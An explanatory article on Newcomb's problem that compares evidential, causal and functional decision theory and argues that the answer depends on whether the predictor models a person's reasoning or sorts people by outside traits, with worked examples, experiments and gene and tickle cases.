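# Endogenous and exogenous predictors in Newcomb's problem

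## Newcomb's problem and two ways to predict a choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever money is inside. A predictor has already forecast the person's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The person knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know its forecast.

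| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Nozick saw in it a clash between two ways of reasoning. One favors taking only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always get $1,000,000, while people who take both boxes nearly always get $1,000. The other favors taking both, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, the person's choice can't change that, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly between the two choices.

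Philosophers have not come much closer since. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions, Newcomb's problem among them. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31.2% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards one box; 39.0% went for two. Specialists are far less divided. A breakdown by field in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* has 73% of 48 decision theorists for two boxes and 21% for one. (Respondents could endorse more than one answer.)

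Most versions of the problem leave some of the rules unstated. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states them. The predictor fills the box before the person starts to deliberate. The person then has plenty of time to think and can reach a new conclusion. They care only about the money and play only once, so they have no reputation to protect. The predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that its prediction is right, and it is the same for people who take one box as for people who take two. Nozick also had the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin. Neal finds that rule unmotivated and remarks that people who follow the usual arguments have no reason to toss a coin.

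### The verdicts of three decision theories

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the right act is the one that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected payoff. To find an expected payoff, one multiplies each possible payoff by its probability and adds up the results. In EDT the probabilities are conditional on the act: how likely is it that the opaque box is full, supposing that the person takes only that box? The answer is R. For a person who takes both boxes it is 1 − R. So:

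Value of one box = R × $1,000,000

Value of both boxes = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At R = 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Neal and *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, by Schmidtz and Wright, both give these figures. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever R exceeds 0.5005. This threshold is close to one half because the sure $1,000 is so much smaller than the $1,000,000 prize. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, R would have to exceed 0.55.

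EDT thus favours one-boxing even with a mediocre predictor. At R = 0.6, the evidential value is $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at this accuracy, but Neal thinks that many people would take only one. Much of the later literature uses an accuracy of 90% or 95% and treats that as high enough to raise the puzzle.

The two formulas hold only if nothing else the person knows bears on whether the forecast is right. EDT has to use all of a person's evidence, and other evidence could make R the wrong number to use. Suppose the opaque box is made transparent. The person can now see whether the million is there, so the choice gives no further evidence about it. Neal notes that in this variant, followers of EDT widely agree with their opponents that taking both boxes is rational.

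Their opponents mostly hold causal decision theory (CDT), under which the right act is the one whose causal effects give the highest expected payoff. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Because the act cannot affect what the predictor did earlier, the same p goes into both lines:

Value of one box = p × $1,000,000

Value of both boxes = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The difference is $1,000 for any p and does not depend on R, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes whether the predictor is right 51% or 99.99% of the time.

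This does not commit followers of CDT to expecting the million. Someone who is about to take both boxes, and who trusts a predictor with R = 0.9, should set p to 0.1 and expect $101,000, as EDT also says. The two theories disagree about what this person should expect from taking one box instead. The evidential figure is $900,000, which is what people who take one box get on average. The causal figure is $100,000, because this person's opaque box is 90% likely to be empty, and giving up the $1,000 would not fill it.

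The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains an argument for the causal comparison. In it, a friend who helped prepare the boxes has agreed to signal which choice would pay more. The friend would signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. A person who would trust the signal therefore doesn't need to see it, and might as well take both boxes even if there is no such friend.

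One-boxers answer that they are the ones who leave rich. The textbook gives the usual two-boxer's reply that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, one-boxers were lucky to face a full box and did not choose well. How persuasive the reply is depends on whether a full box really is a matter of luck, which depends on what the predictor based its prediction on. Calling it luck seems right if the predictor filled the box because of the person's birthplace, but is harder to defend if it did so because it had worked through the person's own reasoning.

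A third theory starts from a similar thought. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that a person should treat a decision as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would lead to the best result. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the person chooses as if fixing that output everywhere the procedure runs and everywhere someone models it. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of how the person reasons is like the second calculator. A person who imagines concluding "both boxes" must therefore also imagine that the model reached the same conclusion earlier and that the predictor left the opaque box empty. In their version the predictor is right 99% of the time, so the expected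 payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

These calculations are the same as in EDT, but R enters them for a different reason. A follower of EDT needs only the act to be good evidence about the box, while a follower of FDT needs the forecast to depend on the decision procedure. Where an act and a bad outcome merely share a cause, as with a bodily lesion that makes people both fond of smoking and prone to cancer, a follower of FDT ignores the correlation and reasons much as a follower of CDT would. FDT therefore gives no definite answer to Newcomb's problem until someone specifies how the predictor works. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor builds an accurate model of the person. Neal points out that a predictor who merely sorts people into categories has no such model, and he is unsure whether FDT would then favour one box or two.

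FDT has very few followers among academic decision theorists. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* is sympathetic to the theory, but repeats a critic's joke about how few there are. FDT still matters here because its defenders made the predictor's method part of the question.

### An accuracy without a method

The standard story gives R, or at least the impression that R is high, but not the source of the accuracy. Nozick imagined a being from another planet with an advanced science, which he did not describe. Later authors have suggested various methods, often in passing. In the textbook's version, a demon scans the person's brain the night before. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Neal's predictor has an examination room where it can record height, weight, head size and perhaps more detailed facts about the brain. It can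 also use school grades and place of birth from the person's history. Neal thinks that requiring the predictor to work from brain states is too restrictive.

All of these fit the wording of the problem, and they can all have the same R. Suppose that half the players are Danes and half are Swedes, and that 90% of the Danes take one box while 90% of the Swedes take both. A predictor that looks only at passports fills the box for every Dane and no Swede. It is right about 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of the people who take two. Another predictor runs a copy of each person's reasoning and is also right about 90% of each group. If a book has persuaded a Swede to take one box, the first predictor will still have left the box empty, but the second will very probably have filled it.

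Schmidtz and Wright conclude that a person can know all the payoffs and probabilities and still be deciding in ignorance, because they may not know the causal structure behind them. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal effect on the opaque box. They would take only the opaque box if they could not rule out some influence, or if all they knew for certain was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000.

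The focus on causation is right, but this test doesn't distinguish the two predictors just described. The passport reader and the predictor with the copy both finish their work before the person enters the room. The act therefore has no causal effect on the box in either case, and Schmidtz and Wright would take two boxes in both. The difference lies earlier, in the person's way of reasoning, which is usually in place before the predictor begins and can therefore influence the forecast without backward causation.

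R also leaves out what the forecast would have been if a given person had chosen otherwise. It measures only how often forecasts match the choices people actually make. The passport reader has a fine record, but if a particular Dane had taken both boxes, its forecast about her would have been wrong. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) makes the much stronger assumption that the forecast is correct and would also have been correct if the player had made the other choice. A record of past successes, however long, does not establish this by itself.

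### Endogenous and exogenous predictors

Here, a person's *principles* are the rules they use to reason to a choice, including any decision theory they hold. A predictor is *endogenous* if it bases its forecast on those principles, so that different principles would have led to a different forecast. It is *exogenous* if it instead bases its forecast on outside signs or on the act itself. The predictor that copies a person's reasoning is endogenous, and the passport reader is exogenous.

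These labels are not standard, and writers who draw the distinction use other terms. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, contrast "predictor-like" things, which in their sense depend on what a person will do, with "lesion-like" things, which do not. In statistics, "endogenous" and "exogenous" already describe variables, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, glosses them as "explained" and "not explained" by the model. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, the forecast is an endogenous variable however the predictor works, because one of the model's equations produces it. A passport reader's forecast would also be endogenous in that sense, although the passport reader is an exogenous predictor.

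The important questions about a predictor are whether its forecast would have been different if the person had held other principles, and whether the forecast matches the person's intention or their act when the two differ.

Sjölander's model makes the question about principles precise, with one variable for the decision theory a person follows and another for the forecast. An intervention on the first variable sets the person's theory from outside, overriding whatever would normally have determined it. If the theory has a causal effect on the forecast, the forecast can adapt and the predictor can stay accurate. Otherwise, the forecast does not change, and the predictor may stop being accurate. Sjölander suggests that eye movements, body language and neural activity could carry such an effect, since a person's theory may influence all of them. Age, sex and education could not, because changing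 the theory does not change them, though they may help explain why someone came to hold it.

A predictor can track people's principles rather well and still be exogenous. If philosophy students tend towards CDT, a forecast based on their enrolment will often be right because of their principles, but a student who abandons CDT remains enrolled and gets the same forecast. Sjölander takes the standard story to allow a person's decision theory to affect the forecast, not just correlate with it, and the comparison between EDT and CDT in his model depends on the size of that effect.

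People generally reason to a conclusion, form the matching intention and carry it out, so a forecast that fits one of these usually fits the others. But someone may sincerely intend to take only the opaque box and then take both after a last-minute change of heart. Neal's conditions allow for this, since the person can reconsider after the predictor has filled the box. Wolfgang Spohn, whom Neal mentions, instead views the decision as having in effect been made before the forecast, so that later deliberation only reveals a view the person already had. Neal objects that this contradicts the ordinary fact that people do reconsider and reach quite different conclusions. If he is right, a predictor who reads intentions before the person deliberates can identify the intention correctly and still be wrong about the act.

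A storyteller may add that the predictor succeeds "regardless of what the person intends". This phrase has two senses, which we can tell apart using the two questions above.

A predictor can forecast a choice without considering the person's reasoning. Suppose it reads only passports and predicts that Swedes will take both boxes. For a Swede, the opaque box is empty whether she intends to take one box, intends to take both or has not yet decided, because the forecast depends only on her nationality. Her actual choice doesn't affect the forecast either. If she takes only the opaque box, the forecast is wrong and she gets nothing. If she takes both, she gets $1,000.

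The phrase can also mean that the forecast matches the act despite any change of mind. Suppose the predictor foresees the act itself and ignores intentions. A man intends to take one box until his hand is on the lid, then takes both. He finds the opaque box empty because the predictor foresaw that he would take both. If he had kept to his plan, it would have contained the million. This is the strong assumption from *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, that the forecast would also have been correct if he had chosen otherwise.

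Foresight also shows that the question about principles is not enough to classify a predictor. With other principles, the man would often have acted differently, and the forecast would have been different too, which makes the predictor look endogenous. But his principles affect this forecast only through his act. If he had held different principles and still acted the same way, the forecast would not have changed. He in fact acted against his principles, and the forecast matched what he did. A predictor who had modelled only his principles would have filled the box, and he would have left with $1,001,000.

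## A predictor that sorts people into categories

The passport reader is about the simplest possible exogenous predictor. Neal has worked out how someone could build a more serious one today, using ordinary statistics and no theory of how minds work. He wants a version of the problem that could really happen. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, calls Newcomb's problem a science-fiction situation that no one will ever face, and other philosophers doubt that anyone could have good reason to believe in such a predictor. A feasible version would answer both complaints and let people apply their everyday sense of cause and effect.

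### Building the forecast

Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, so they probably also differ in how often they take one box. The predictor begins by choosing some traits that it can observe. Neal's example uses four: whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These traits sort people into 16 categories. A trait can help predict the choice without influencing it. Height probably has little influence, but shorter people are more often women, and women and men may choose differently.

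The predictor then needs to know each category's share of the population and the rate at which its members take one box. It can get the share by counting a sample, but the rate is harder to get because what people say about a hypothetical case is a poor guide to what they do with real money. Neal's predictor therefore deceives people from each category into believing that they face a genuine Newcomb problem. It claims an accuracy that it does not yet have, and perhaps bribes others to testify that it predicted their choices correctly. Then it checks whether the rates it observed would let it predict as accurately as it claimed. If not, it tries again with new people and a lower claim. Once it can achieve the accuracy it claims, it can start telling participants the truth. Neal concedes that the claimed and achievable accuracy may never match at a level high enough for EDT and CDT to disagree,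 since people who hear a different figure may choose differently, but he thinks this is unlikely.

With many traits, sampling every category becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no traits would produce more than a million categories. The predictor would then have to estimate the rates with a statistical model that assumes the traits combine in fairly simple ways.

The last step is to turn rates into forecasts. Forecasting whatever most members of a category do usually gives different accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers, and Neal's version of the problem requires them to be equal. In his worked example, one category has 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. The other has 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. Out of 1,000 people, the larger category then has 40 one-boxers and 760 two-boxers, and the smaller has 110 one-boxers and 90 two-boxers. Under the majority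 rule, the predictor forecasts two boxes for the larger category and one box for the smaller. It is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%).

To make these equal, the predictor randomises. Let p₁ be the probability that it forecasts one-boxing for a member of the larger group, and p₂ the same probability for the smaller group. Then:

Accuracy for one-boxers = (40p₁ + 110p₂) / 150

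Accuracy for two-boxers = (760(1 − p₁) + 90(1 − p₂)) / 850

Many pairs of values make the two lines equal. The best pair is p₁ = 0.139 and p₂ = 1, which gives R = 0.770 in both. The predictor then fills the box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group. It predicts 77% of all participants correctly, down from 87% under the obvious rule, but its accuracy no longer depends on which choice a person makes.

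A predictor that randomises can knowingly make a forecast about someone that is more likely to be wrong than right. Neal gives a case in which all the one-boxers belong to a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and 60% of that group take both boxes. To reach the highest equal accuracy, about 0.94, the predictor has to forecast one-boxing for 94% of the group, even though most of its members will take both boxes.

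### What the chooser may know

For a participant in the two-group example who knows R but not their own group, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both. The choice is evidence about whether the box is full because it is evidence about the participant's group. Of the 150 one-boxers, 110 come from the smaller group, where every box is full, compared with only 90 of the 850 two-boxers.

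Now suppose that the participant learns their group and its forecast rate. In the larger group, the box is full with probability 0.139 whatever the participant does, because the predictor's random draw is independent of their deliberation. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $139,000, and taking both has an expected value of $140,000. In the smaller group the box is certain to be full, so the values are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. EDT now favours taking both boxes in either group, as CDT already did.

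Neal excludes such cases with a condition on the chooser's knowledge: nothing that the person knows while deliberating may alter the probability that the forecast is right, given the act. Let C stand for a correct forecast, A₁ for taking one box, A₂ for taking both, and B for everything the person knows. The condition is:

P(C | A₁ and B) = P(C | A₂ and B) = R

The informed member of the larger group fails it badly. For that person, the forecast is right with probability 0.139 if they take one box and 0.861 if they take both. The predictor's overall accuracy is still 0.770, but that figure no longer applies to this person.

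Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, tell a story that breaks the condition, apparently without meaning to. Two contestants appear on a game show. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed both beforehand. The first, a single working parent of three, takes one box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates scoff at the first contestant's choice. She tells the host that Cassandra asked her only about being a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000.

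Viger and his co-authors favour one-boxing, and their joke is at the student's expense. Neal thinks that she chose correctly in a bad situation. She knows the only thing that Cassandra knew about her, and she knows how philosophy students choose, so she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty, just as if it were transparent. Taking only that box would have left her with nothing.

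She does break the condition, but whether EDT recommends that she take both boxes depends on how sure she is about her fellow students. Suppose she is 98% confident that 95% of them take both boxes, and allows a 2% chance that 95% take one. Suppose she also considers herself typical and believes that Cassandra goes with the majority. Taking one box is then a little evidence that she was wrong about the majority, and it raises the probability of a full box to about 28%. For a follower of EDT, one box is now worth about $279,000 and both boxes about $2,000. The two theories still disagree, even though an accuracy of 28% for one-boxers is far below the advertised 99%. With these prizes, EDT favours one box whenever taking it makes a full box more probable by over one in a thousand. Neal's condition is much stricter. For EDT to recommend both boxes, the student would have to be almost certain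 of how philosophy students choose.

The story also fits badly with the argument it introduces. According to Viger and colleagues, a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions are coherent over time. A player's psychological make-up influences both her final choice and, through the interview, the forecast. They compare this to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who plans to leave it out will hit the ball badly. Similarly, they argue, the only reliable way to get the million into the box is to be disposed to take one box and then to do so. This argument is reasonable if Cassandra detects the disposition. She does not detect it by asking about enrolment, since a student can change her mind about the problem and stay enrolled. The argument needs an endogenous predictor, but the Cassandra who questions the student is exogenous.

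A category predictor meets Neal's condition most easily when participants do not know which group they belong to. This is quite plausible for brain volume but hard to imagine for age or birthplace. The condition can also hold when people know their group, provided that the groups are equally large and nothing they know suggests that one group chooses differently from another. If the groups differ in size, the condition holds only roughly. Neal simulated a predictor with R = 0.7 and groups of 80% and 20%. A person with no prior view about the rates should put the accuracy at 0.717 after learning that they are in the larger group, and at 0.631 if they are in the smaller. A predictor's good overall record can come mostly from a large group, so members of a small one have less reason to rely on it.

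Private knowledge has a similar effect. A philosophy student who used to be a military intelligence officer may doubt that the predictor's record with other philosophy students applies to her. In another of Neal's simulations, again with R = 0.7, the participant has a trait that the predictor ignores and that only a fifth of people share. The participant should then lower their estimate of the predictor's accuracy to about 0.56, which is still high enough for EDT to favour one box. Neal suggests that the predictor could limit such doubts by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that a participant's unusual traits may be common within them.

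### The case for taking both boxes

For a predictor of this kind, Neal thinks, taking both boxes is plainly rational. The familiar objection is that one-boxers leave richer, and in his two-group example they do. But the averages look different once the groups are separated:

| | One-boxers | Their average winnings | Two-boxers | Their average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 40 | $139,000 | 760 | $140,000 |
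| Smaller group | 110 | $1,000,000 | 90 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 150 | $770,000 | 850 | $231,000 |

Within each group, two-boxers do better by $1,000. One-boxers lead overall only because most of them belong to the group with the full boxes. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A member of the larger group who takes one box stays in that group and gives up $1,000.

Neal makes a related point with what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the whole population forms a single category. Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto. The predictor estimates how many of them would take one box. If most would, it fills the box for every participant, and otherwise it fills none. Participants learn that the majority is 80%, but not which choice the majority makes. Someone who gives the two possibilities even odds, and who sees themselves as a typical Torontonian,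 will treat their own choice as a clue. If they take one box, the probability that it is full is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If they take both, the probability that the opaque box contains the million is 0.2. EDT therefore favours taking one box, with an expected payoff of $800,000 against $201,000 for taking both, exactly as it would if the predictor examined each person and was right 80% of the time. But here everyone's box has the same contents. Whatever the majority chooses, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so one-boxers can't use the "why aren't you rich?" argument against them. One-boxers expect to find a million in the box and two-boxers expect to find it empty, because each takes their own choice as evidence of what most people do.

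Neal returns to the usual problem by imagining a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which church they attend, what they have read and much else. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and participants don't know how. It might have the library's records, and reading *The Divine Comedy* might incline people towards one box, or towards two. Or it might have everyone's bowling scores. Neal argues that a person who knew the true explanation in full would take both boxes, whatever it was. If taking both boxes is better under every possible explanation, it is also better for someone who doesn't know which one is true. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because there are too many explanations to picture.

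A follower of EDT can accept everything except the last step. Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that a person faces one problem before learning the explanation and a different problem afterwards. The act is a symptom of what is in the box only until the person learns the explanation. They can therefore consistently take one box before learning it and both boxes afterwards, as EDT says the participant in the two-group example should. Insisting that the answer must stay the same assumes that only the causal effects of an act matter, which EDT denies.

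The reply is consistent, but it commits its defenders to avoiding free information. Suppose that, after the predictor has filled the boxes, a participant in the two-group example gets an unexpected offer to learn their group. A follower of EDT who accepts will take both boxes whatever the answer is. Before hearing it, they have an 80% chance of being in the group where taking both is worth $140,000 and a 20% chance of being in the one where it is worth $1,001,000, for an expected $312,200. Declining the offer and taking one box is worth $770,000. So a follower of EDT should refuse, and should even pay a large sum not to be told, although the answer cannot change what is in the box. A defender of EDT might accept that. Still, Neal seems to have the stronger argument when the predictor uses only traits the person cannot change by thinking.

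A predictor that uses only height and birthplace is exogenous for any one participant. But it got its rates by watching other members of the group reason and choose, and a group with different principles would have produced different rates. Under FDT, a participant might therefore have a reason to take one box if they believed that most people in the predictor's sample had used the same decision procedure as they do. Sharing their height and birthplace would not be enough. Neal himself recommends one-boxing only when the predictor simulates the person's thoughts.

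### Experiments with pretended predictors

Nobody has built Neal's predictor, but psychologists have told participants that they had something like it. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, added a Newcomb problem to the end of a session in which 40 people had answered several dozen questions. Most of these concerned the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. The participants then read about a fictitious program, supposedly developed recently at MIT, that had analysed their answers and predicted their final choice. The first box held 20 points and the second held 250 or nothing. Participants were told that 92% of the people who took only the second box had found the 250 points, against 17% of those who took both. In the experiment, 65% of participants took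 only the second box.

Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something they do not really believe they can influence. Neal agrees that one-boxing was a mistake but doubts that the experiment tested Newcomb's problem. Only about a dollar was at stake, and the session took about 40 minutes, so participants had little time to deliberate. Nobody knows whether they thought the program's record applied to them.

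The experiment did produce some evidence that prediction by category could work. Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule, based on participants' earlier answers about the Prisoner's Dilemma, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. With prizes of 20 and 250 points, EDT favours one box at any accuracy above 54%. Neal warns that the 70% and 71% figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people. He counts the rule as prediction by category, with patterns of answers as the categories. But those answers come partly from a person's principles, and someone with other principles might have answered differently. A predictor that used the answers would therefore be at least partly endogenous, unlike one that used height or birthplace.

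Later results suggest that people's choices depend heavily on how an experimenter presents the problem. In the first of two experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, participants read about a reliable predictor with no stated method, and 84 of 99 one-boxed. The description in the second experiment added that a machine had collected information about the person before the game and used it to make the prediction, and 61 of 92 participants two-boxed. The added sentence may not explain the difference, because the researchers also recruited from a different website and replaced two comprehension questions about correct predictions with four that included incorrect ones. They suspect that the questions mattered more, since most of Shafir and Tversky's participants took one box after reading a similar description of the method. In both experiments the researchers excluded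 about 71% of recruits, many for failing those questions or other checks.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, used an AI system as the supposed predictor. They recruited 1,305 people across four preregistered studies. The first two studies used real money, with a certain $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other. Participants read that an AI had already predicted their choice, but they were not told how accurate it was, and no AI actually made a prediction. In the first study, 41% of those who faced the AI took one box, compared with 26% of those for whom a random wheel filled the box. In the second, 45% took one box with the AI and 15.3% with a random generator. Letting participants chat with a language model first made little difference, with 42% of them taking one box. Across these two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of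 one-boxing by 3.39.

Naito and Shirado interpret this as a shift towards evidential reasoning, but the participants' own estimates of the AI's accuracy give that interpretation limited support. With these prizes, EDT favours one box only if the accuracy is above two thirds. People who faced the AI in the second study put its accuracy at about 62% on average. At 62%, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so EDT would recommend taking both. Some participants no doubt rated the AI above the average, but one-boxers did not rate it significantly more accurate than two-boxers did. Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also expect to act as they had anticipated, and so see the prediction and the act as linked. Some one-boxing has nothing to do with prediction, since 15.3% of people gave up the dollar even when a random generator filled the box.

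The third study comes closest to Neal's scheme, because its stories mention a method of prediction. In one story, an employer's AI compares a job candidate with many past candidates. In another, a phone company's AI uses a customer's demographic details and past usage. In the last, a freelancing platform's AI builds psychological models of its users. Across the three stories, people made the equivalent of the one-boxing choice in 26.7% of cases with an AI predictor, 36.6% with a human expert and 10.6% with no predictor. The size of the effect varied between stories, but so did the setting and stakes, so the comparison cannot establish whether people respond differently to a predictor that sorts them into groups than to one that models their minds.

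## A predictor that reads a gene or another cause of the inclination

Height and birthplace may help a predictor without influencing the choice, but a gene that inclined people towards taking one box would help cause the choice as well as predict it. Suppose half the population carries such a gene, and that 90% of carriers take one box while 90% of non-carriers take both. The predictor tests each person for the gene and fills the box only for carriers. Its accuracy, R, is then 0.9 for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

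The gene influences the person's inclination, which influences the act. The gene also influences the result of the blood test, which determines the forecast and so the contents of the opaque box. The gene is therefore a *common cause*, an earlier factor behind both the choice and the forecast. The act influences neither the gene nor the forecast. This predictor is exogenous even though the gene affects what people choose, because someone who argues herself into a new view of the problem keeps her genes and gets the same forecast.

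### Gene cases without a predictor

In 1969, Nozick compared Newcomb's problem with two cases in which a gene influences a choice. In one, a man slightly prefers an academic's life to an athlete's, but the tendency to choose the academic life is inherited together with a fatal disease. In the other, two brothers face a Prisoner's Dilemma and know that a gene for refusing to cooperate runs in the family, so each brother's choice is evidence of what the other will do. Nozick thought that the man should follow his preference and that the brothers should refuse to cooperate, because their choices can't change what they inherited.

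The best-known case of this type is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a hidden condition causes both the habit and cancer. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, uses a version with a gene and calls it "Big Tobacco's Dream". Since smoking really does cause cancer, readers have to fight their own knowledge to follow the story. For this reason, Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, replaced cigarettes with chewing gum. In his story, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. Then a second study finds a gene that makes people both prone to abscesses and fond of gum:

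| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows of the table, because the saliva it produces kills the bacteria. The first study's figures of 90% and 10% are just outside the range the table allows, but the story doesn't depend on them. If 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene, about 85% of chewers and 15% of non-chewers die. A follower of EDT who knows only this will not chew the gum, and a follower of CDT will. Most people agree with CDT here, including many who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

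Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, asked one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from the gene cases. He admitted that Newcomb's problem was less clear than those cases, and that failing to find a difference would not prove the two-boxers right. Many two-boxers think there is no difference.

### Resolving in advance

Yudkowsky distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the chewing-gum problem by what a person could achieve with a resolution made beforehand. If people could make resolutions they were certain to keep, someone who resolved to take one box before Newcomb's predictor examined her would cause it to put the million in. Even a follower of CDT would make that resolution, though she might later wish she could break it. But nobody would have a reason to resolve never to chew gum, because the resolution would not remove the gene.

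The blood-testing predictor fails this test even though the boxes and prizes are the usual ones. A person could resolve to take one box years before giving blood, and the result would be the same. In Yudkowsky's version, the resolution was worth making because the predictor could detect it. A two-boxer can accept all this and still maintain that taking both boxes is better once any predictor has finished. But the test does show that Newcomb's problem and the gene cases can differ in structure, and that whether they do depends on the predictor's method.

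The same difference explains the recommendations of timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. If the predictor runs a model of a person's reasoning, both theories recommend one box, because the forecast depends on the output of her decision procedure. If the predictor uses a blood test for the gene, imagining a different output changes neither the gene nor the forecast, so taking both boxes gains her $1,000. By the same reasoning, she chews the gum. A follower of FDT can therefore take one box with the first predictor and both with the second, even if R = 0.9 for each. CDT recommends both boxes in either case, while EDT recommends one if R is all the evidence the person has.

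### The tickle defence

Some followers of EDT dislike the verdict it seems to give in the gene cases, and argue that it doesn't give that verdict. The gene has to influence the choice somehow, presumably by making one option more attractive. A person who notices the attraction already has the evidence about the gene that her act would have given her. Philosophers call the attraction a "tickle" and the argument the "tickle defence".

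Suppose that 95% of carriers feel a pull towards one box, and that 5% of non-carriers feel it too. Of the people who feel it, 90% take one box; of those who don't, 10% do. The gene affects the choice in no other way. Among 1,000 people, 500 then feel the pull and 475 of them are carriers, whichever choice they go on to make. The expected payoffs under EDT are:

| What the person knows | One box | Both boxes |
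|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her own inclination | $860,000 | $141,000 |
| That she feels the pull | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| That she does not feel it | $50,000 | $51,000 |

Once the agent knows whether she feels the pull, EDT agrees with CDT. The pull *screens off* the act from the contents of the box, which means that, given the pull, the act provides no further information about what is inside. This holds even if the pull is an imperfect sign of the gene, provided that the gene influences the choice only through the pull.

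That proviso is hard to meet. Suppose the gene also has a slight effect that nobody feels, so that among people with the pull, 91% of carriers take one box and 89% of non-carriers do. For someone who feels the pull, taking one box is now worth about $951,000 and taking both about $941,000. A difference of two percentage points is therefore enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing again.

The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to secure the proviso with a more general kind of tickle, the *metatickle*, which is a person's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) sets out the argument. Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. If she knows those beliefs and desires, the act gives her no further evidence about the cause. Richard Jeffrey, who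 developed EDT, gave a similar defence based on the beliefs and desires a person has when she finishes deliberating.

Nozick had noticed the difficulty in his own example. A man who prefers the academic life already has evidence of the bad inheritance, and becoming an athlete anyway would do little to remove that evidence. For the example to work, the tendency would have to appear in his decisions but not in his preferences, and Nozick could not see how to make such a case coherent.

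A thought experiment known as Newcomb's soda comes close to what he wanted. A person in a clinical trial drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random, and does not know which. One soda produces a subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other a subconscious desire for vanilla, and she can discover which desire she has only by seeing which ice cream she picks. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will get $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Of earlier participants, 90% of those who ate chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. EDT therefore favours chocolate, which has an expected payoff of $900,000, compared with $101,000 for vanilla. CDT favours vanilla, and FDT should agree, since nobody's reasoning influenced the random assignment.

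The soda blocks the simple tickle defence because it produces no feeling to notice. But the 90% may not apply to this person. If earlier participants chose by taste and she chooses by calculating her winnings, the soda may influence her much less than it influenced them. Eells could add that a desire that had no effect on her calculation would not explain her choice. For the case to remain a problem for EDT, the storyteller must specify that the soda also sways people who calculate, in a way that they cannot detect.

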